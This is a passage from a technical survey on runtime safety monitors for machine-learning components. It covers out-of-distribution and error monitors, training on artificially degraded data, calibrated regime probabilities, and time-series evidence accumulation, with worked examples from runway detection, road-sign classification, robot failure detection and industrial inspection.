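The second test added brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or noise to the same images, at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position did not change, so the operating-conditions monitor could not detect any of this. A selection of the results shows how differently the other two behaved:

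| Change to the images | Hazard with no monitor | OOD monitor: residual hazard | OOD monitor: availability cost | Error monitor: residual hazard | Error monitor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
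| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

Heavy noise is the best case for OOD detection. The network was wrong on 82% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected them all. The error monitor missed 94% of the errors, perhaps because the noise also disrupted the internal values it relied on. With light noise, the OOD monitor again rejected practically every image, which eliminated the hazard but effectively shut the system down, even though the network was right on 68% of the images.

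Medium frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the OOD monitor rejected only 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same share as for clean images. The blur presumably had little effect on the four properties the monitor measured, and an OOD monitor can guard only against the kinds of change it can detect.

Dario and colleagues recommend using an OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then an error monitor for the rest. They accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such images are fairly rare. But they conclude that these monitors still reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

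### When is it reasonable to refuse unfamiliar inputs?

The objections so far assume that someone can check whether the system was right, but a developer deciding what to do in untested conditions often cannot. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that engineers make safety claims only for the conditions a system is designed for. Outside those conditions the system may still work, but the evidence for its safety no longer applies. A system that detects it has left those conditions can switch to a safer mode or ask a person to take over.

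Detecting unusual inputs does not catch every failure, as the example of a road-sign reader built for Europe shows. A Chinese sign is outside its intended conditions, and a rare European sign may be inside them but barely represented in the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could reasonably flag both. A third sign may be well represented, but the network may have failed to learn it because of how the developers trained the network. Refusing unfamiliar inputs would not prevent that error.

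The case for refusing also depends on the costs. Let q be the probability that the system's output is wrong, L the harm from acting on a wrong output, and C the cost of refusing. Refusing is better on average when

q × L > C

If a wrong output does 1,000 times as much harm as a refusal, refusing is worthwhile whenever the probability q that the output is wrong exceeds 0.1%. A developer who has never tested the system in fog may have no evidence that its error rate in fog is that low. Refusing is then a reasonable precaution, even though most of the refused outputs might have been right.

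By the same calculation, the system should also refuse familiar inputs if their error rate is above 0.1%, in which case the developer should not be using it at all. Refusing only unfamiliar inputs makes sense when testing has shown that the risk is acceptable in familiar conditions but not elsewhere. It also requires a safe alternative. A car may be able to slow down and stop, but an aircraft close to the runway still needs a pilot or another way to find it.

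A developer can put an upper limit on the availability cost of this precaution without any failure examples. In the simplified measures, the share of inputs that a monitor rejects is the sum of its safety gain and its availability cost, so the availability cost cannot exceed the rejection rate. The developer can measure that rate from unlabelled logs, provided they represent the conditions the system will meet. For example, a monitor that rejects 2% of inputs rejects correct outputs on at most 2% of inputs.

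Testing can reduce unnecessary rejections. The runway network's error rate was 24% in light fog and 20% on clean images, but the OOD monitor rejected 40% of the foggy images. A developer who tested the network in light fog and found its accuracy acceptable could add those images to the normal data so that the monitor rejects fewer of them.

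## How can artificially degraded data replace missing failures?

To test how a runway detector copes with light fog, a developer can use software to add haze to images from a clear day. The developer already knows where the runway is in each image, so it is easy to measure how much worse the detector does. Artificial examples like these can also serve as the second class of training data for a failure detector, in place of the real failures that safe operation doesn't supply. Developers can borrow unrelated data, generate points just outside the normal data, or simulate the faults themselves. But every such example relies on a guess about what real failures are like, and the guess may be wrong.

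### Borrowing unrelated data

Outlier exposure trains a network on its normal data together with a large collection of unrelated examples. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned image classifiers this way. For a normal image x of class y and an unrelated image x′, the loss is

loss = −log p_y(x) − (λ/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

K is the number of classes, and λ is the weight on the outlier term (0.5 in the image experiments). The first term is smaller when the classifier gives the correct class of a normal image a higher probability. The second is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the classes for an outlier. With ten classes, the second term before multiplying by λ is 2.3 for an even spread, but 4.2 if the classifier puts 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others. The classifier therefore learns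 to make less confident predictions on unfamiliar images, which makes its maximum softmax probability a better anomaly score.

The researchers tested the classifiers on kinds of outlier that were not in the training data. At a threshold that caught 95% of these outliers, the false alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 62.7% to 38.5% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Exposure also reduced the high-likelihood problem in a density model trained on CIFAR-10, raising its AUROC for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar from 0.16 to 0.76.

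The method assumes that whatever distinguishes the borrowed outliers from normal data will also distinguish real failures. The outliers don't have to look like the failures. For example, a house-number classifier became better at recognising emojis as unfamiliar after exposure to photographs of natural scenes. The variety of the outliers matters more than their resemblance to failures. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to the ten CIFAR-10 classes hardly helped, while a CIFAR-10 classifier kept improving until it had seen about 30 CIFAR-100 classes. Using normal images with added noise as outliers did not work at all, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

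Later work has found more limits. The outlier exposure that Li and colleagues tested did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier recognise handwritten digits as unfamiliar, perhaps because digits look so different from photographs. *AOE* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to training the network to give every class equal probability on every outlier. A wolf resembles a dog more than a truck, and training the network to ignore this makes outliers harder to separate from normal images. *AOE* instead uses a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target, but its advantage shrinks when the outliers have little in common with the normal classes.

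### Generating points at the edge of the normal data

A developer with no suitable collection of outliers to borrow can generate them. The simplest way is to scatter points evenly over all possible inputs, which amounts to choosing a uniform reference measure. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that such points are useful even when the developer has some real failures. In its example, the known sick patients all have high blood pressure. Suppose blood pressure is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the density at some very low reading is 0.01 for healthy patients and 0.0001 for the known sick ones. An ordinary classifier treats this reading as healthy, because it is 100 times as common among healthy patients. If evenly spread artificial points make up half of the anomaly class, that class has a density of about 0.5 at the low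 reading, and the classifier flags it. In tests on five data sets, adding artificial points could improve detection of both known and unknown anomalies.

Evenly spread points become less informative as the number of measurements grows. Suppose normal data occupy the middle half of the range on each of 50 measurements. A boundary one and a half times as wide in every direction would still exclude all but about one in 1.8 million of the points. A classifier could draw this loose boundary, make almost no mistakes in training, and miss every failure just outside the normal region.

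Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, place the artificial points closer to the normal data. They work with a network that locates and names objects in photographs, and generate outliers among its internal features, where there are far fewer dimensions than in the pixels:

1. Fit a Gaussian cluster to the features of each known class, with the same covariance for all classes.
2. Draw points from each cluster and keep only the least likely ones, which lie near its edge.
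3. Train the network to give these points a high energy score and real objects a low one.

The ordinary energy score missed 60% of unfamiliar objects from one photograph collection and 55% from another when the network was trained on driving scenes and the threshold accepted 95% of familiar objects. Training with the generated points reduced these rates to 44% and 36%, without making the network worse at finding familiar objects. The best competing method did almost as well, missing 47% and 37%.

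This approach assumes that failures lie outside the clusters in the network's features. It can help with a moose on the road only if the network's features for a moose differ from those for cars and people. It cannot help if the network gets a familiar object wrong.

### Simulating faults and searching for counterexamples

A simulator can produce the failure itself, with all the signals that precede it. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, studied an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway while taxiing, and must stay within 5 metres of it. Their monitor forecasts

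y = |distance from the centre line| − 5 m

for the next few moments, and a failure is any moment when y is zero or more. Because y is a continuous quantity, safe runs are informative too: an aircraft that drifts 4.8 metres off the line has not failed, but y = −0.2 shows how close it came.

The monitor forecasts a distribution for y and bases its alarm on the unfavourable tail. If the forecast is a Gaussian with a mean of −1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, its 95th percentile is −0.18 metres and the monitor raises no alarm. With a standard deviation of 0.7 metres, the 95th percentile is 0.15 metres, so the monitor warns of a failure even though the most likely outcome is safe. Sharifi and colleagues found that this kind of forecasting worked well on simulated runs of the aircraft and a self-driving car.

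Random simulations may contain few failures, or many copies of the same one. Developers can instead use a counterexample search, in which they train a monitor, search the simulator for a run that it wrongly classifies as safe or unsafe, add that run to the training data, and repeat. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) uses this kind of refinement to learn when a self-driving system is about to leave the conditions it can handle. *EvoEye* (2026) refines a driving monitor in a similar way, and notes that each simulated run takes a lot of computation and that a search can keep finding similar mistakes and miss other weaknesses.

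Simulation relies on the real system failing for the same reasons as the simulated one and giving the same warning signs. A search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. For example, if the simulated camera never gets dirty, the search can't find failures caused by dirt.

### A monitor trained on haze and blur

Vardal and colleagues apply artificial degradation to the road-sign classifier from the earlier examples. Their method has seven steps:

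1. Identify conditions that could make the classifier less accurate, and choose transformations that imitate them.
2. Apply every combination of the transformations, at several intensities, to a clean set of images.
3. Run the classifier on each degraded set and measure its accuracy.
4. Label each set with the degradation regime that its accuracy falls into.
5. Pool the labelled images and divide them into training and test data.
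6. Train a monitor to predict the label from a single image.
7. Test the monitor.

They chose fog and heavy rain as the conditions, and haze and blur as the transformations. Haze mixes each pixel's colour x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

The intensity ε runs from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which fills it with the haze colour. Haze multiplies the difference between any two pixels by 1 − ε, so at ε = 0.8 the image keeps a fifth of its contrast. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights that follow a Gaussian curve and add to 1. For example, weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turn a sharp edge with brightness values 0, 0, 100, 100 into a softer edge of 0, 25, 75, 100.

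The clean data were 4,110 photographs of German speed-limit signs from the classifier's own test set, on which it was 98% accurate. Using test photographs was sensible, since accuracy on the classifier's training images would probably have been too optimistic. The researchers first tried intensities of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, then looked at the results and reduced the range to avoid unrealistic images. The final levels were 0, 0.16, 0.40, 0.64 and 0.80 for haze, and 0, 0.12, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.60 for blur. Combining the five levels of each gives 25 versions of every photograph, including the unaltered original, for a total of 102,750 images.

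| Classifier's measured accuracy | What the car does | Data sets | Images | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Drives normally | 15 | 61,650 | 60% |
| 40% to 70% | Limits its top speed | 7 | 28,770 | 28% |
| Below 40% | Hands over or stops | 3 | 12,330 | 12% |

The monitor is a small neural network trained on 82,200 of these images. It predicted the right label for 92% of the other 20,550, and its class probabilities could serve as both an alarm and an estimate of the degradation level.

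The labelling is the most useful part of the method because each label depends on how much the haze harmed the classifier's performance, not on how unusual the image looks. If the developers later improve the classifier, they can run it on the same images, relabel them and train a new monitor without having to record a dangerous drive.

### How much does 92% accuracy show?

A monitor that labelled every image "normal" would be right 60% of the time. The trained monitor is right 92% of the time, so it makes a fifth as many errors. But overall accuracy can be high even if the monitor does badly on unsafe images, the smallest and most dangerous group. The test data contain about 2,466 of these, and the monitor's 8% error rate amounts to 1,644 errors, enough to miss two thirds of the unsafe images. Vardal and colleagues therefore also report results for each class, and a safety case would need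 those separate rates.

The labels also describe whole data sets, not single images. Suppose the classifier averages 90% accuracy on the normal sets, 55% on the restricted ones and 30% on the unsafe ones. A perfect monitor would let the car drive normally past 22% of the signs the classifier misreads, and the classifier would have correctly read almost half of the images that made the car slow down or stop. That may be acceptable for choosing a speed, but such a monitor would be a poor way to decide which individual readings to trust. The labels of sets close to a threshold are also somewhat arbitrary. With 4,110 images, a measured accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a set measured at 70.5% may belong in the band below.

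A more serious concern is how the researchers divided the data. They describe pooling the images with each label, shuffling them, and putting 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. This procedure doesn't keep the 25 versions of a photograph together. A test image would almost certainly have other versions of the same photograph in the training set, about 19 of the 24 on average.

Every photograph appears 15 times as normal, seven times as restricted and three times as unsafe, so recognising it would not reveal the label. But a network trained on the same sign at other levels of blur can compare the test image with those versions. On a new sign, it would have to tell whether the image is blurred or the sign is faded, distant or badly lit. The test may therefore be easier than real use, by an unknown amount. Cross-validation, which the researchers also used, has the same weakness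 if it shuffles individual images. A better test would assign 3,288 original photographs to training and the other 822 to testing before degrading any of them. *Tri-Info* (2026), a paper on robot monitoring, takes this precaution by splitting its data by whole robot runs before cutting the runs into shorter overlapping pieces.

Even with that correction, the test would cover only the 25 combinations of haze and blur used in training. It included no intermediate levels and no noise, darkness or raindrops. It also left out real fog, which hides distant things more than near ones, so the background fades before the sign does. A network may learn to recognise digital haze instead of the loss of detail that makes a sign hard to read, much as the classifiers of Hendrycks and colleagues memorised artificial noise. Vardal and colleagues call their work an initial demonstration and say that real degradation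 is more complex and uneven than their transformations.

Developers can test for this problem without any real failures by withholding one kind of artificial failure from training, for example by training the monitor on haze alone and testing it on blur. *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (2026) describes such a protocol for computer failures that withholds each type in turn. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) similarly trains with outliers that resemble the normal data and tests on very different ones, then does the reverse. A monitor that fails such a test is unlikely to detect unexpected real failures, but one that passes may still have learned something that all the artificial failures share and real ones lack.

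### Do detectors trained on artificial failures find real ones?

Factory inspection allows a direct comparison because some factories have enough real defects to test on. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) used 3,085 photographs of reusable plastic containers, 1,156 of which showed defects. They made artificial defects by filling irregular patches of a normal photograph with other textures, and trained a simple classifier on features from a pretrained network. They repeated the experiment on a standard benchmark of textures and objects. The table gives the AUROC on real defects.

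| Test images | Trained on artificial defects only | Trained with 10% of the real defects | Angle between artificial and real defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable containers | 0.70 | 0.88 | 73° |
| Benchmark textures | 0.995 | 0.994 | 42° |
| Benchmark objects | 0.87 | 0.89 | 65° |

Artificial defects worked as well as real ones on the textures and almost as well on the objects, but much worse on the containers. A developer who tested the method only on the benchmark would have greatly overestimated its performance on the containers. Using even 5% of the real defects raised the AUROC on the containers to 0.81.

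The angle is a possible explanation. Real and artificial defects both move an image's features away from the normal average, and the angle measures how much the two directions differ. An angle of 0° means that the directions are the same, and 90° means that they are unrelated. Some of the angle comes from variation among defects, since two halves of the real container defects differed by 23°. The angle was largest where the artificial defects worked worst, but this compares only three groups. It was almost as large for the benchmark objects as for the containers, yet the AUROC was much higher for the benchmark objects, so the angle is probably not the whole explanation.

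How a detector uses the artificial defects also matters. Wahyudi and colleagues tested three detectors that use them to learn what normal images look like, instead of as examples of the failure class. With no real defects in training, they scored 0.87 to 0.90 on the containers, about as good as the classifier with 10% of the real defects. Changing the kind of noise that shaped the patches made no reliable difference, so these detectors apparently only need artificial defects to differ from normal images. But one detector's score fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, when a new recipe made the patches too small for it.

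Other recent papers disagree about how realistic the defects should be. *Synthesis4AD* (2026), on 3D scans, calls realism a prerequisite, because a detector trained on unrealistic defects may learn to recognise traces of the editing. It supports the realism of its own artificial defects by showing that their features are closer to those of real defects than other methods' are. But the features come from a model trained in the same project, which may bias the comparison. *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images* (2025) suggests that quantity and realism both help in the right order. Training first on many crude defects and then on fewer realistic ones worked best, the reverse order worked worst, and training on realistic ones alone gave an accuracy of 87.2%. Producing more examples may help little, since *ASBench* (2025) found that the proportion of artificial defects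 had no significant effect on detection.

The results from robots are more encouraging, though the method needs some real failures to start from. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) took the robot's motion from a recorded failure, inserted it into a recording of a successful attempt, and had a video model generate what the cameras would have seen. From 27 failures they made 108 candidate videos and kept 75 that showed a failure. Six of these showed a different failure from the one intended, so they labelled each video by what happened in it. Vardal and colleagues take the same precaution when they measure the classifier's accuracy instead of assuming that haze is harmful.

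They then trained one detector on 66 real recordings and another on the same recordings plus the 75 videos. In a separate session with the real robot, the first caught 28 of 36 failures and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 clean runs, while the second caught 33 and raised none. The test was small. Even if the second detector caught every failure the first did plus five more, five differences all favoring the same detector would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers also corrected or excluded some test recordings after looking at false alarms, which may have affected the comparison.

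In a second experiment with other robot tasks, the generated videos raised one model's accuracy from 84.4% to 97.0% on a task with a drawer. On the task where the detectors were weakest, putting tubes into a rack, the same model stayed at 58.5% and a larger one improved only from 49.6% to 54.1%.

Simulation can also replace only part of a failure. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trains a detector on a language model's internal signals to recognise when someone is using the model for hacking. Running real hacking tools to collect training data is laborious, so the researchers also trained a detector on conversations with simulated tool responses. They tested it on conversations where the tools really ran, using a version of AUROC limited to low false alarm rates. It scored only 0.012 lower than a detector trained on real tool runs, with a 95% interval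 from 0.025 lower to 0.001 higher. Changing the model that wrote the training conversations could matter more, lowering the score from 0.926 to 0.897 in one case. The conversations with real and simulated tools came from the same artificial hacking campaign, so the comparison supports simulating the tools but does not test whether the detector would recognise real attackers.

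## How can output probabilities give both an alarm and a degradation level?

The monitor that Vardal and colleagues trained on artificial haze and blur sorts each image into one of three degradation regimes: normal, restricted or unsafe. A network of this kind computes a probability for each regime and labels the image with the most probable one. The probabilities are more useful than the label because a car can use them both to raise an alarm and to estimate how often its sign classifier is currently wrong.

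### Probability of degradation and expected error

Let qₖ be the probability that the monitor gives to regime k for the current input x. An input belongs to only one regime, so the probability of any degraded regime is

P(degraded) = q_restricted + q_unsafe = 1 − q_normal

Now let eₖ be the classifier's measured error rate in regime k. The probability of an error splits into one part for each regime:

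P(error | x) = Σₖ P(regime k | x) × P(error | regime k, x)

The monitor estimates the first factor, and the developer's tests give an average for the second. Putting the two together gives

expected error = Σₖ qₖ eₖ

Suppose the monitor outputs q = (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) and the error rates are e = (0.10, 0.45, 0.75).

| Regime | Probability q | Error rate e | q × e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.055 |
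| Restricted | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.158 |
| Unsafe | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.29 |

The probability of degradation is 0.45, and the expected error is almost three times the normal rate. But normal is still the most likely regime, so a car that used only the label would continue at full speed.

The expected error can change while the probability of degradation stays at 0.45. The expected error would be 0.26 if all of that probability fell on the restricted regime, and 0.39 if it all fell on the unsafe regime. An alarm based only on the probability of degradation would treat the two cases alike.

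Using eₖ in the formula assumes that, once we know the regime, nothing else about the image makes an error more or less likely. This is rarely true of single images. The normal regime in the road-sign example contains unaltered photographs, on which the classifier was 98% accurate, but it could also include a set of hazy photographs on which accuracy was barely 70%. A single error rate for the regime would then be too high for the clear photographs and too low for the hazy ones. The expected error, like the regime labels, is therefore better suited to choosing a speed than to judging a single reading.

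### Choosing an action

To choose an action using the probabilities, a developer needs to know what each action costs in each regime. The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units. For each action, the last column shows the sum of its costs, each multiplied by the probability of its regime.

| Action | Cost if normal | Cost if restricted | Cost if unsafe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
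| Drive normally | 0 | 10 | 100 | 13.5 |
| Limit top speed | 1 | 1 | 20 | 2.9 |
| Hand over or stop | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Limiting the speed has the lowest expected loss. Most of the expected loss from driving normally comes from the unsafe regime, even though its probability is only 0.10. Acting on the most likely regime would be right if all mistakes were equally serious, which is rarely true of safety systems.

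With only two choices, to raise an alarm or not, the rule reduces to a threshold. If a false alarm costs F and a missed degradation costs M, an alarm is worthwhile when

P(degraded) > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on P(degraded) is 0.10. A developer who can't say how much worse a miss is could instead treat P(degraded) as an anomaly score and set a conformal threshold from normal runs.

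The expected error can also serve as the error probability in the earlier rule for refusing an output. If a wrong output does five times as much harm as a refusal, the system should refuse whenever the expected error exceeds 0.20.

### Correcting for how common each regime is

These decisions depend on accurate probabilities, and the probabilities depend on how common each regime was in training. In the road-sign data, 60% of the images were normal, 28% restricted and 12% unsafe. Those shares reflect how many haze and blur combinations fell into each regime, not the weather on real roads. Suppose the shares in deployment are 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%.

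Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule. Let tₖ be the share of regime k in training, dₖ its share in deployment, and fₖ(x) the density of its inputs. In training, the correct qₖ is proportional to tₖfₖ(x). In deployment it is proportional to dₖfₖ(x). If fₖ has not changed, it is enough to multiply each probability by dₖ/tₖ and rescale:

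q′ₖ = qₖ(dₖ/tₖ) / Σⱼ qⱼ(dⱼ/tⱼ)

| Regime | Original q | d / t | Product | Corrected q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.55 | 0.98 / 0.60 = 1.633 | 0.8983 | 0.975 |
| Restricted | 0.35 | 0.015 / 0.28 = 0.054 | 0.0188 | 0.020 |
| Unsafe | 0.10 | 0.005 / 0.12 = 0.042 | 0.0042 | 0.005 |

The probability of degradation falls from 0.45 to about 0.025, and the expected error from 0.29 to 0.11. The best action is now to drive normally, which has an expected loss of 0.66, against 1.09 for limiting the speed.

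The correction assumes that images within each regime look the same in deployment as in training, which is doubtful for the road-sign data. Only one in fifteen of the normal training images was unaltered, while on most real drives nearly all of them would be. An image with a normal probability of 0.55 presumably comes from the hazier end of the normal regime. Suppose that such images made up a third of the normal training data but only 1% of normal driving. Then f_normal(x) is 3% of its training value. Including this factor in the correction returns the probability of degradation to 0.46 and the expected error to 0.29, almost exactly their uncorrected values. Without it, the correction would have let the car drive at full speed because clear days are common, although that is weak evidence about a hazy image.

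A developer could avoid this by training the monitor to predict each of the 25 combinations of haze and blur separately. The same formula can then correct the frequency of each combination, and adding up the results gives the regime probabilities. Each combination would also have its own measured error rate, so the estimate would no longer treat clear and hazy images as equally reliable.

Often nobody knows the deployed frequencies. Saerens and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled operating data by repeating two steps:

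1. Correct the monitor's probabilities for every logged input, using the current estimate of the frequencies. The first estimate is the training frequencies.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over the whole log, and use the averages as the new estimate.

They tested this on artificial data with two equally common classes in training. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, the method estimated its share at 14.7% on average over ten runs. Correcting the outputs with these estimates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true frequencies. But an overestimate of several percentage points would be a serious problem for a developer if the degraded share were only 2%.

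An older method extends the lower bound on the failure rate from earlier. Suppose a monitor flags a share a of normal cases, m of logged cases and g of degraded ones. Then the degraded share of the log is

π = (m − a) / (g − a)

Normal data alone give only a bound because g cannot be estimated from them. Artificial degradation can provide an estimate of g. With a = 5%, m = 12% and g = 90%, the bound of 7.4% becomes an estimate of 8.2%, provided that real degradation triggers the monitor as often as artificial degradation does. In the test with a 10% class, this method's average estimate was 18.1%, somewhat worse than that of the repeated correction.

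### Are the probabilities right?

Even with the right frequencies, a network's probabilities may be too extreme or too cautious. Probabilities are calibrated if they match the frequencies of what they predict. Among all the images to which a calibrated monitor gives a 45% probability of degradation, 45% are in fact degraded. (Conformal calibration is a different procedure, which limits false alarms without producing such probabilities.)

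A monitor can be calibrated without being informative. If it output 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12 for every image, it would be perfectly calibrated on the road-sign training mix, but its output wouldn't help distinguish fog from sunshine.

Two measures are common. The expected calibration error groups predictions by the probability of the top class, compares the average probability in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and the true value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The Brier score suits a regime monitor better because the expected error depends on every probability. If the true chances in the example were 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35, the top probability would be exactly right, but the expected error would be 0.36 instead of 0.29.

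Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a trained network. It divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax, and the developer chooses the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct classes on a held-out calibration set. With T = 2, the example's probabilities become (0.45, 0.36, 0.19). Normal is still the top class, but the probability of degradation rises to 0.55 and the expected error to 0.35.

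The calibration set for temperature scaling must include degraded examples. If it contains only normal ones and the monitor already ranks normal first for all of them, the best fit is a temperature T as close to zero as possible, which pushes the top probability towards 1 for every input.

A monitor that is well calibrated on one kind of data may be poorly calibrated when conditions change. Suppose a monitor computes one number s from each image, where s follows N(0, 1) in normal conditions and N(2, 1) in degraded ones, and both conditions are equally common. The correct probability of degradation is then 1/(1 + exp(2 − 2s)), which is 12% at s = 0. A new camera lowers every value of s by 1 but leaves the sign classifier as accurate as before. Now s = 0 is equally likely in either condition, so the correct probability is 50%, but the monitor still outputs 12%. No choice of T would fix this,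 because the camera has shifted the logits and T only rescales them.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) measured how realistic changes in the data affect calibration. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, including reading chest X-rays and mammograms, and tested them on images from other scanners, places or populations. For single models, the most reliable remedy was to enlarge the calibration set by about a tenth with unrelated photographs of textures. Temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a method designed for changed conditions. But better calibration on changed data often meant worse calibration on familiar data. Averaging several models also helped, but adding texture photographs then tended to make calibration worse. These models classified images by their content,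 so the results may not carry over directly to a monitor that predicts degradation regimes.

### Conditions that fit no regime

Calibration cannot help when the true condition is not one of the monitor's regimes. The regime probabilities must sum to one, so a monitor whose only regimes are haze and blur divides all its probability between them, even if snow has covered the sign. Its output is the probability of each regime given that one of them applies.

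In the example with s, a reading at s = −10 is ten standard deviations below the normal average and even further from the degraded one. Both densities are tiny, but the formula uses only their ratio, so it gives the normal regime a probability above 99.99999%. A high probability of normal operation may therefore just mean that the other regimes fit even worse.

Researchers who diagnose machine faults call this the open-set problem. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) defines it formally. The training data contain one healthy class and several known faults, and the test data also include faults absent from training. The monitor must identify samples from the known classes and reject the others.

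To reject an input, a monitor needs an absolute measure of how well the input fits each class. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026), on bearing faults, combines two tests. The relative test divides the distance to the nearest known class by the distance to the second nearest, and rejects the input if this ratio is above 0.3. The absolute test rejects any input more than three standard deviations from the nearest class. An input 20 standard deviations from one class and 100 from the next has a ratio of 0.2, so it passes the relative test, but the absolute test rejects it.

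A one-class check placed before the regime probabilities does the same job:

1. Compare the input with examples of every known regime. If it fits none of them, report an unknown condition and take the safe action.
2. Otherwise, compute the regime probabilities and correct them for the deployed frequencies.
3. Compute the probability of degradation and the expected error, and choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

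The check has to cover every known regime. A one-class detector trained only on clear images would flag fog as unknown, even though the developer has measured how the classifier performs in fog. With a conformal threshold of α for each regime, the check wrongly rejects at most a fraction α of inputs from known regimes, because it rejects an input only if the input fails the test for every regime, including its own.

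Eslaminia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring*, built such a check for ultrasonic welding, which joins metal parts by vibration. Their data covered new, worn and damaged tools on three kinds of surface, with 30 welds for each of the nine combinations. They trained a network on the six combinations with new or worn tools and treated damaged tools as unknown. For each known class, they used PCA to reduce the network's internal features to a few directions. A weld matched the class if it lay within three standard deviations in every direction. They labelled a weld unknown if it matched no class, and assigned it to the matching class if there was exactly one. They used the network's softmax probabilities only when a weld matched several classes.

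The check detected every weld made with a damaged tool and classified 94% of the others correctly. The researchers then added one new class using five labelled welds and reached 98% accuracy overall. Accuracy dropped when they added three new classes at once with very few examples. The data set is small, and a damaged tool may be easier to detect than a subtler fault. The bounds need no examples of unknown faults, but a developer also has to choose the network layer and the number of PCA directions without knowing which faults the check will have to detect.

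A check on whether a system is within its intended conditions can use data other than the model's input. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, suggest using a car's GPS position to check whether a classifier for German road signs is still in Germany. An uncertainty wrapper is a component that estimates a model's error rate from outside the model. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes its two parts. A decision tree divides the intended conditions into regions with similar error rates, much like regimes, and a separate model estimates the probability u that the input lies outside those conditions.

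A cautious way to combine the two is to count every output outside the intended conditions as wrong:

expected error ≤ u + (1 − u) Σₖ qₖ eₖ

If the probability u of an unknown condition is 0.10, the original example's expected error rises from 0.29 to 0.36. A conformal p-value can't replace u because it is not the probability of an unknown condition. Without a good estimate of u, it is safer to use the check only to accept or reject the input. An unknown fault that looks like a familiar regime will still pass any such check.

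### Combining evidence over time

One hazy image may be a smear on the lens, but twenty in a row suggest fog. Vardal and colleagues point out that a monitor for a continuous stream could require several high-risk inputs before it warns. A hidden Markov model does this with probabilities. It assumes the system has a hidden state, such as stable or degraded, and that each reading depends on that state.

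Let b be the current probability that a machine is degraded, w the chance that a stable machine degrades between two readings, and r the chance that a degraded one recovers. Each update has two steps. The first allows for a change of state:

b⁻ = (1 − r)b + w(1 − b)

The second uses the new reading y. If f_D(y) and f_S(y) are its densities in the degraded and stable states, then

b = b⁻ f_D(y) / [b⁻ f_D(y) + (1 − b⁻) f_S(y)]

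Suppose a machine starts out stable, r is 0.001, and each new reading is three times as likely if the machine is degraded. The probability of degradation then grows as follows:

| Suspicious readings in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.01 | 3% | 11% | 29% | 55% | 79% | 92% |
| w = 0.001 | 0.3% | 1% | 4% | 11% | 27% | 52% |

With w = 0.01, the probability is about 1% after one suspicious reading followed by a reading that is three times as likely in the stable state. If there are several regimes instead of two states, the same updates give a qₖ for each regime, and the developer can use these values in the expected-error formula.

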